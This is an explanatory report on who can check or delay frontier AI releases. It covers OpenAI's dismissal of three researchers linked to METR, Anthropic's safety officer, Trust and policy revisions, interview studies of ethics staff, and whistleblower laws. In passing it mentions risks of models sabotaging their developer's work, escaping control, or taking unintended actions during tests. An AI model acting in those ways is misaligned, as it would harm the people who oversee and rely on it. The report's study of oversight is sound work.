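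OpenAI told NPR that each of them had violated its policies more than once. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in their letter. In the letter, they had asked OpenAI to carry out its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to let its safety researchers work openly with outsiders.

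OpenAI calls its policies "clear", but the researchers say the company was still making up the ones for the Hugging Face inquiry. Both could be right if OpenAI had clear general rules on secrets but had not explained how they applied to an investigator with access to its internal records. The company could settle much of this dispute by publishing the policies with their dates, without revealing anything about its models.

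OpenAI's statements about METR are also hard to reconcile with Korbak's account. The company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident when it spoke to Forlini. It told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that the mishandling included this work. Korbak says this work was the only reason he was given. METR knows what he told its staff but declined to comment.

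### Whether OpenAI retaliated against the three

The timing is consistent with both explanations. OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Balesni about five weeks after METR's critical report, which they had helped make possible. The dismissals also came a month after the article in The Information, a plausible length of time for a leak investigation. On 12 September, between these events, Altman publicly promised to give outside evaluators more access. The promise would have been odd if he wanted to punish staff for cooperating with METR, unless he had given in to outside pressure and resented it.

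OpenAI has given the same general reason since 1 October, the mishandling of sensitive information, which counts in its favour. But it has not publicly identified a document, a recipient or a rule for any of the three. The three say its reasons differed from person to person and that it gave them nothing in writing. OpenAI also dismissed them at the same time and described them in one statement, which makes it harder to judge each case separately. Korbak and Balesni may have told outsiders too much, while Wang may have only clicked on the wrong message.

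Comparisons with other staff partly support OpenAI's case. Nearly 400 of its employees, including its chief scientist, signed the petition on pacing, and nobody has reported that OpenAI dismissed anyone for signing. Publicly supporting a slowdown was therefore safe, at least alongside hundreds of colleagues. The dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov also show that OpenAI already treated unauthorised sharing as a serious offence in 2024, so it did not invent the offence for these three. But if Aschenbrenner's account is true, his case counts against OpenAI, because he too had consulted outside researchers about safety and learned only afterwards that the company called it a leak.

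OpenAI has not explained how it chose whose phones to check. The most important comparison would be with other employees who talked to METR, Redwood or similar groups. Korbak was unlikely to be the only one who did so in August, and some of his colleagues may also have used Signal. OpenAI has a good defence if it searched everyone's messages and dismissed only those who had shared secrets, but not if it began with the three people it found most troublesome.

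Korbak and Balesni both say that OpenAI objected to how the three dealt with outside safety groups, and OpenAI's statements partly confirm this. The public evidence does not establish Balesni's further belief that OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Whether OpenAI dismissed them for misconduct or in retaliation depends on what they shared and what the rules allowed, which only OpenAI and the three of them know.

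The uncertainty may matter more to the remaining staff than whether the dismissals were justified. A tester who finds something alarming might want to ask a specialist at another organisation whether she has understood it. But she knows that three experienced colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, that two of them say it was for talking to outsiders, and that OpenAI won't say exactly what they did wrong. She will probably keep her question to herself, even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for all three dismissals.

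### What followed, October to December 2026

On 29 October, Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about what they called OpenAI's decision "to fire apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, and to continue a pause until independent oversight was in place. According to their letter, the pause covered training, testing and the use of tools by the company's most capable models.

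The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. A full reply would supply much of the missing evidence on comparable treatment. But Democrats were in the minority in the House, so they could not compel the company to reply, and no reply seems to have become public by early December.

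The three bodies that the researchers wrote to do not appear to have answered publicly either. The Safety Advisory Group was unlikely to, because its job is to judge models. The Safety and Security Committee was better placed to answer, because it could have asked management for the investigation file and announced whether the evidence supported the dismissals without disclosing anything confidential. It may have reviewed the evidence privately, but that would not reassure employees who are wondering whether they can still talk to METR.

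The researchers' most specific warning was that OpenAI might use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. In mid-November, however, the company announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. OpenAI had told reporters in October that it was finalising such contracts, so it may never have intended to end that work.

They had also asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The company said it agreed with their recommendations, but it does not seem to have published such rules. Outside evaluators now work inside the company, so many more of its staff will have conversations like Korbak's.

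## Anthropic's named safety officer, board and trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires a named executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve its riskiest decisions about training and release. Google assigns this approval to an unnamed "governance function", and OpenAI assigns it to its chief executive or his delegate. Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers were co-founders with other senior jobs, which made them hard to dismiss but also gave them a large stake in the models they reviewed.

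### What the officer approves

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, covers catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons or sabotages its own developer's work. The company's safety officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and makes sure the safety work has enough resources. He also receives reports of breaches, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and proposes changes to it.

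The central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company's specialists assess its models, draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead. Both have to approve, so the officer could presumably hold up a launch that Amodei wanted, though the policy does not specify what happens if they disagree.

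Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, but it can release smaller upgrades between Risk Reports. The officer has to approve "relevant" decisions, a word the policy doesn't define. Because he also interprets the policy, he helps decide which launches need his approval.

Sam McCandlish, then chief technology officer, held the post for its first year. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024, and Anthropic began looking for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the work across teams.

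### How objections and breaches reach the board

After approving a Risk Report, the two executives must promptly send it to the board, along with their decision and the internal feedback. This rule would have helped the Google reviewers whose advice against releasing Bard went no further than their director. At Anthropic, the board should at least learn of the specialists' doubts, though possibly only in summary.

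Many employees can also check what the executives approved. At least 200 receive the full report, and everyone with ordinary security clearance gets a lightly redacted one. Until July 2026, all of them received the full version. Anthropic narrowed the group because it was growing quickly and some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. They can go to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to him, and if the complaint is about the officer, they can take it to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. In March 2026 it also published a process for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to its changelog (Anthropic,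 2026).

This procedure suits an employee who discovers that a team skipped a required test. It is less useful to one who thinks Amodei and the officer approved a model too early. The policy leaves that judgement to them, so the employee would have no breach to report.

### The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to hold the company to its stated aim of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In July 2026 the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic (2026) said that the trustees are independent of its management and investors and own no shares in it. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

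The Trust's main power is to elect directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board of seven seats in early October. The Trust could fill four of them but had left one empty. The three directors it had chosen sat alongside three others, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Amodei could break a tie, so he could have outvoted the Trust's directors if they had tried to stop a launch.

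Anthropic sold shares to the public the following month. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, while the Trust still elects most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and Bernanke's appointment fits that description.

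The board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that rivals already create. This rule is stricter than OpenAI's, which allows the company to relax its safeguards on a similar argument as long as it says so publicly. But the Anthropic executives who make the argument also judge whether they have relied on it heavily enough to need approval.

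Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's consent to the choice of reviewers. This is valuable for trustees who are not AI specialists, because they can get an expert opinion that management did not write.

The board and the Trust learn of a decision on an ordinary release after the two executives have made it. Under the 2024 version of the policy, the executives had to tell them before going ahead with a release. The directors can still object and could ultimately replace the chief executive, but in 2023 OpenAI's directors found that power hard to use.

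### What the February 2026 revision changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that unconditional promise and separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry.

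For models that could stand in for one of the world's few leading experts on biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers have security strong enough to stop even well-funded attackers. But for its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use.

Anthropic still commits to delays in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections match theirs. It concedes that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

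Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research on the best models. The revision also added the Risk Reports and a public Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic grades itself on the roadmap's goals but does not treat them as firm commitments.

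Critics felt that Anthropic had broken its promises. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that it had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He noted that Holden Karnofsky, who had argued for the change inside the company, was not there when it made the original promises. Another critic recalled that in several years of conversations, Anthropic's employees had never said the promises depended on what competitors did.

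On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. This gives some support to both sides. Fixed thresholds are a poor basis for firm promises if nobody can measure them confidently, but the company also dropped its promise to pause just as its models were getting close to one of them.

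Before the revision, a specialist who found that a safeguard was missing could point to a rule that said the company had to stop. Now she has to persuade two executives that the risk outweighs the benefits, including the benefit of keeping up with competitors. The revision also means that more people will read her findings, but this helps her only if they are willing to act on them.

### One named executive

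If one of Anthropic's Risk Reports is badly wrong, everyone knows which two people accepted it, unlike with Meta's chatbot rules. An officer who knows he must answer for a decision also has a strong reason to ask for another test before making it.

Companies have dismissed many of the reviewers who objected to their plans, but Anthropic would find it very awkward to dismiss Kaplan, a co-founder who belongs to the group that controls the company. He also understands the models well enough that he would be hard to mislead about a test result.

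The same facts make him less independent. As chief science officer, he is partly responsible for how good the models are, so as Responsible Scaling Officer he reviews work he helped direct. He has worked with Amodei since before they founded the company, and much of his wealth depends on its success. Amodei has a stronger version of the same conflict. According to a profile reposted on Readwise, in early 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

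The officer can also propose changes to the rules he applies, which the board must approve. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its security standard so that it no longer required protection against technically sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released the first model it applied that standard to. Its argument was reasonable, since a terrorist is more likely to trick a public chatbot than to recruit an engineer who can steal the model. But the argument would have been more convincing coming from a reviewer with no part in the launch.

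An outsider in the post would be more independent but would know less and might struggle to get executives to listen. A better solution would be to keep the named officer and require someone with no research or product job to approve major releases as well. Anthropic already does something like this when it asks the Trust to approve arguments about competitors.

### Amanda Askell and Claude's character

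Amanda Askell, a philosopher, leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character. She is the main author of Claude's constitution, a document published in January 2026 that explains how Claude should behave and why. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so her ideas about honesty and when to refuse a request affect millions of conversations. Few reviewers at other companies have had as much influence on a product.

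This is different from power over a release. Suppose Askell thought that a new model agreed too readily with users. She could change the guidance and ask for more training, and because she works on the model early, she might solve the problem before any reviewer saw it. If the training failed and the launch was a week away, she would have to persuade the people who approve releases, because the Responsible Scaling Policy gives her no part in that decision.

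The constitution may have some force without her. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record all its important development work and use AI to search the records for problems, including training that conflicts with the constitution. If that works, a colleague could object to a change in Claude's training by citing the published constitution, which is harder to dismiss than one employee's opinion.

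Specifying a good character for a model does not guarantee good behaviour, so somebody still has to test the model. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, which describes the team that develops Claude's persona, also lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that Claude took during tests and internal use.

### Models held back in 2026

Anthropic's longest release delay of 2026 involved its Mythos models. Amodei described it in October, replying to a critic who thought the company was not engaging with objections to its conduct. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said Anthropic first had the models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, it gave access to a few partners who used them to defend against such attacks.

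Amodei said this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending his own record, but the loss was probably real, because customers would have paid for the models in February. In return, defenders could look for weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) counts more than 33,000 serious security flaws that defenders have found with Claude. The advantage didn't last long. By October, Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting such flaws.

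Anthropic's leaders chose to hold Mythos back; the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks, which OpenAI's framework does track. Staff must have tested the models to discover how dangerous they were, so reviewers supplied the reason for the delay, but it is not public whether they asked for it or Amodei proposed it.

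### The delay to pretraining

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

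He said no incident had prompted the decision, and Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. That pause was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the company had introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, according to its *Announcements* page.

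One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and need its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another reader replied that the company was making other sacrifices, which are harder to explain this way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

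Investors did not seem to mind the delay, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent that morning, 11 days after they began trading. The company had also just raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), so it could easily afford to wait. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what Amodei would do if caution threatened the company's survival. Still, the delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected in October, when he took the filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

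Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for laws that would slow all developers, and presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards them. The delay therefore served his political argument as well as the work on security. In his announcement, Amodei says "we" decided and names no reviewer. Somebody must have judged that the existing protections fell short, and under the policy the officer approves development decisions, so he was probably involved. But the chief executive clearly wanted the delay, and nobody has described a case in which the officer refused him.

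As a trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. This is one of the smaller measures, but it may help reviewers more than the six weeks. It should give testers more time than the roughly one week that GPT-4o's testers had before its public launch. Amodei thinks a law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for a much more powerful model.

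### The resignations of Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led a research team working on safeguards, resigned on 9 February 2026 and published a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in the organisation. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule or releasing a particular model too soon.

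His research included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and an early safety case, so it could inform decisions about releases, but it did not give him the authority to approve them. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. The reply corrected some of the headlines but did not address what he had written about values.

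Jacob Coxon also resigned over concerns about AI safety. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters. The more than 100 protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which developers use AI models to build more capable successors. Nolan describes him only as a former employee and does not link him to a review role or a dispute over a launch.

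Neither man was dismissed, and both openly criticised the company or its industry. Anthropic makes such criticism easier by promising in its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

Nolan reports no reply from Anthropic to Coxon personally. She presents the waiting period in Amodei's essay as a response to some of the critics' concerns about recursive self-improvement. The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement, which the protesters wanted to ban, and Amodei still maintained that stopping AI development altogether was neither possible nor desirable.

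## What interviews with ethics staff show about their power

Most disagreements between ethics staff and product teams never become public. Researchers have learned about them by interviewing staff, usually on condition of anonymity. The earliest of the main studies dates from late 2019, a year before Timnit Gebru left Google, and its interviewees described problems that later cases made familiar.

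### Three studies, 2019 to 2023

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them based in the United States. Fourteen of the 26 worked only on responsible AI, and 11 worked on it as volunteers in addition to their official jobs. Their employers mostly acted only when journalists or regulators put pressure on them. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model it was about to deploy.

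The researchers then presented their early results at a workshop during a machine learning conference. They divided the participants into 13 groups, described a typical AI company to each, and asked what would help its ethics work. Several groups said the company should first ask whether to build a system at all, and must stop work if the answer was no. They therefore called for a veto at several levels of a company. But the participants had chosen to attend and were advising an imaginary company, so the workshop is evidence of what people in the field want, but it didn't test whether a veto works.

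*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. The researchers found that companies had published ethical principles without giving ethics staff the authority to apply them, so the staff had to persuade colleagues one at a time. One of the few interviewees outside ethics work, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because ethical problems "rarely surface", although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

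Ahlawat and colleagues asked whether ethics work changes products. Between February and July 2023 they interviewed 26 people at eight companies, half of them at social media companies and half at companies that sell software to businesses. They left out legal and policy staff, and researchers who had no contact with product teams. They concluded that companies had settled for "minimum viable ethics", which covers little beyond harms that might break a law or spoil a product.

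All three studies depend on people's accounts of their own work. None followed a launch from beginning to end, so they can't show how often a reviewer's objection was right.

### Who decides

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product managers held most of the power because they controlled the schedule and the budget. If a dataset was faulty, for instance, the ethics team might have to persuade the product manager to pay for a new one from the project's budget.

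The staff interviewed in 2023 described similar negotiations. In one, an ethics team wanted to stop a generative AI product from handling certain sensitive requests. The product team refused because it considered the feature a selling point, but it accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system.

For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product management jobs in several countries. The managers mostly thought they were applying rules set by people above them, and they passed difficult ethical decisions upwards. Some, especially at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with the ethical issues. One said of his company's many approval steps, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

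Product managers have a reason to play down their own responsibility, but both descriptions may be accurate. A manager can refuse a reviewer's request for three more weeks of testing without asking anyone, but may not be able to grant it if a vice-president has promised customers a date. A reviewer can therefore spend a month persuading a manager who doesn't have the authority to agree.

Google funded this research, and a large technology company helped recruit the interviewees, although the researchers promised them that the company would not see the data. The survey is weaker evidence than the interviews because fewer than half of the respondents were product managers and many worked in industries such as manufacturing and retail.

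### Why reviewers hear about products late

Ethics staff had good experiences when product teams consulted them while still deciding what to build. More often, teams came to them after training the model and shortly before launch. Gabriel, an ethics specialist with a background in philosophy (the researchers changed all names), thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if teams came earlier, and wondered why they didn't.

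Ethics staff had limited power partly because consulting them was usually voluntary. A product manager who asked for advice early lost time immediately, over a problem that might never arise. Executives set launch dates partly to please investors. Product teams worked towards goals two weeks to three months away, while ethics staff wanted to plan much further ahead. Some release dates were secret even from the people who were supposed to check the product.

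Late consultation limits what a reviewer can ask for. One interviewee had stopped recommending fixes such as collecting new data and suggested only what a team could still do in its last few weeks. Another described a list of forbidden words that a company introduced before public demonstrations of its most important new products. The list broke other systems in the company, and a word list doesn't fix whatever in the training data made a model produce the offensive text.

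### Measuring harm and fixing it

Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring harm than over fixing it. Measuring requires little of a product team, but a fix may delay the launch or remove a feature. The staff could explain in detail how they had found and measured a problem, but many knew little about how the product team then made its decision. An applied scientist who joined a major launch three months before release was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best."

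Some staff accepted this division of labour because they believed their job was to provide good information, and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. That is reasonable if managers are also held responsible for harm, but their careers usually depend on launching the product.

Ethics staff also have trouble measuring how products behave. One ethics team could not get access to the version of a product that customers would use, so it had to write software to collect the product's answers from outside. Engineers who agreed to test for fairness often wanted to know what score would count as a pass, perhaps 80 or 85 per cent. Usually there was no pass mark in either the law or the research. Without one, the product team is free to decide that a poor score is good enough.

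A required release process strengthens the reviewers' position, mainly because product teams have to come to them. At one company the process was optional at first, and ethics staff went around "banging on virtual doors" to find willing teams. It later became compulsory, with support from company leaders. Teams then expected the review and had to think about possible harms beforehand. Senior leaders read the documents and sometimes asked whether a team had picked only its best results. Reviewers could also separate fixes needed before release from those that could wait.

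The survey of product management staff supports the same conclusion. The odds that a respondent had carried out red teaming were about 14 times higher at companies with a policy on generative AI. For example, if 2 in 100 respondents did it at companies without a policy, about 23 in 100 would do it at companies with one. But a company may write a policy and start red teaming as part of the same plan, so the policy need not be the cause.

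Even a required review may be only advisory. The scientist whose findings didn't matter worked at a company with well-defined release procedures, and Bard had also gone through a formal review.

### Personal ties and personal risk

Where no process required a review, ethics staff depended on people they knew. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, would find out which member of a product team had the most influence and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, said that asking engineers for help took diplomacy: "You're supposed to ping them, but you can't ping them too much."

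Ethics staff spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the others, so a fault that one team fixed could survive in another team's product. The indifferent teams may well have needed the most attention.

Personal influence is also easily lost. Technology companies frequently rearrange their teams, and one intern had three bosses in three months. After such a change, a reviewer may have to start again with a manager who doesn't know her. Several people in the 2019 interviews also said that colleagues listened to their concerns because of their rank, an advantage that a junior volunteer who found the same problem would not have had.

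The same individuals bear the risk. Volunteers had trouble getting credit for ethics work in their performance reviews, and some risked their promotions by doing it. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to discover a serious fault just before a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. Interviewees thought people from marginalised groups felt such pressure more strongly, and many mentioned Gebru as a warning. When someone like Dave leaves, the company also loses the contacts that made product teams listen to him.

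### What had changed by 2026

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published up to August 2025. Two thirds of the studies used interviews. The review partly revises the earlier picture of lone volunteers, because studies from about 2023 onward describe more specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and required documents. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

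The reviewers' lack of power seems to have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Formal review boards were still rare, and those that existed often lacked clear authority. A smaller study, *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), reports that the staff it studied, who built recommendation systems at large technology companies, all spent at most a tenth of their time on fairness.

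The 120 studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because many relied on interviews with similar people in the same few countries. Five of the nine researchers who wrote the review work at Microsoft, which employs many staff of the kind they describe. But neither fact gives them an obvious reason to exaggerate the reviewers' weakness.

### What ethics staff do to win, and what it costs them

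Citing the law was the most effective tactic Ahlawat and colleagues heard about. One interviewee said that a single lawyer calling something a legal requirement would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement". The recommendation staff also found it much easier to talk to lawyers than to their company's fairness team, perhaps because a lawyer can say what a product must do, while people still disagree about what fairness means. But the tactic fails where no law applies, and some ethics staff found that legal compliance had displaced other projects, such as explaining to users how a system makes its decisions.

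Others appeal to commercial interest. Kate, who had held ethics roles at several companies, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them make a better product. This works well for faults that annoy customers, such as a chatbot that invents facts, but less well when a harm affects few people or makes money. James, the intern with three bosses, worked at a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His job was to prove that it would lose more by letting harmful material spread than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence strong enough to convince anyone. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) describes developers who, under pressure from clients, left fairness out unless the client asked for it.

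A tool that engineers can use without help lets a small ethics team reach many products. One team added a fairness measure to the system its company used for A/B tests, in which different users see different versions of a product. Engineers then saw the fairness result beside the commercial ones, but they could ignore it. A tool can also mislead people who don't understand it. In one study covered by the 2026 review, developers ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what each meant, then picked some of them to argue that their model was fair.

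A senior sponsor can provide money and staff, and support a reviewer when a product team refuses a fix. Someone once told Dave that everything would change if he could persuade the chief executive to make fairness one of the company's main targets. But the reviewer's work then depends on one person's continued interest. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that an ethics team's work could be "wiped out overnight". Microsoft's Ethics and Society team lost most of its members soon after executives decided to hurry OpenAI's models to customers.

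Some staff use the fear of scandal to persuade colleagues. In 2019 they would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, found out about a product. A reviewer who keeps predicting scandals that don't happen, however, will find it harder to be taken seriously. A real crisis gives staff more power, and during elections or public unrest some could change a model with little argument. One engineer turned an emergency measure for sensitive content into a lasting project, but the extra power usually ends with the crisis, and by then the product may already have hurt people.

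### People the interviews miss

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined said that they had signed confidentiality agreements or that their company's lawyers had advised against taking part. Four participants refused to be recorded. The missing interviews could bias the results either way. Someone who left after a bitter dispute may have signed an agreement to keep quiet, and a reviewer whose advice the company usually takes may see no reason to spend an hour discussing obstacles.

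Researchers also found many interviewees through referrals from earlier ones, so their samples tend to contain people who know each other and share opinions. They rarely interviewed executives, who could explain why they rejected a reviewer's advice. Only 9 of the 161 studies in the 2026 review included anyone from Asia.

For judging recent events, the largest gap in the research concerns staff who test the most advanced models for catastrophic risk. Most of the 161 studies cover older kinds of AI, such as systems that rank posts or predict whether a borrower will repay a loan. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they expect the speed of work and the high stakes to create different problems.

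Some of the findings probably apply to these testers anyway. OpenAI's testers were consulted late, with about a week to test GPT-4o, and they measure dangers while executives decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Other findings fit them less well. Their companies' own rules require tests before a major release, so they don't have to search for a product team willing to let them in.

Anonymous interviews are the usual way to find this out, but they would be difficult because so few people do this work. A manager could recognise a tester from an account of one unusual test, and the test itself may be a trade secret or useful to someone building a weapon. Researchers would probably need the company's permission to talk to these testers, so the company would know whom they had interviewed.

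## Laws, contracts and outside auditors that protect or weaken a reviewer

In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. A reviewer who is dismissed for objecting to a launch therefore can't win in court just by proving that this was the reason. She needs a law that protects both the kind of objection she made and her choice of whom to tell. Such laws have protected employees who complain of race or sex discrimination for decades, but legislators only recently wrote one for employees who warn that an AI model is dangerous.

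### What California protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. It applies to any company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

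SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a developer losing control of a model that then injures someone. A tester who checks whether a model can help make weapons clearly qualifies, but a researcher who studies bias probably doesn't, and neither does a contractor who runs the same tests as an employee.

Under California's new AI law, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens about 50 lives or $1 billion in damage from a single incident of a listed kind (Booth, 2025, *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*). The list covers expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; and models that escape control. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the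 deaths would fall outside the definition.

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, but she doesn't have to be right. She can tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague on the safety staff who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list of permitted recipients does not include journalists or outside safety groups.

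Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, the company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and send its officers and directors a quarterly summary of all reports. The channel would help a reviewer whose boss had cut her objection out of a report, as happened in Google's review of Bard, but only if the objection concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. A quarterly summary may also reach the directors long after the launch.

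SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she sues, she can also demand records of how the company treated colleagues who broke the rule she is accused of breaking. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

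Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that this older law covers all employees in every industry, but only when they tell the government or someone with authority over them about something they reasonably believe is illegal.

Together, the two laws could help reviewers. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks its own rules may also break the law. If a framework required a sign-off and an executive launched a model without it, any employee who reported this to a superior would have a good claim to protection. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks leave the final decision to executives, who can release a model against their reviewers' advice without breaking any rule.

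In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits SB 53 with protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees their rights, but finds the protection inadequate. The protection is narrow for a reason, because a law that covered every disagreement over a product would make it hard to dismiss anyone who had ever criticised a launch. Still, California could have covered contractors and more kinds of serious harm without protecting every disagreement.

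### The European Union and the proposed federal law

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had another good reason. Contracts cannot remove these rights.

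The EU Whistleblower Directive protects a worker who reports to her company or directly to a public authority. It also protects her if she goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. California's AI law doesn't protect workers who go to the press.

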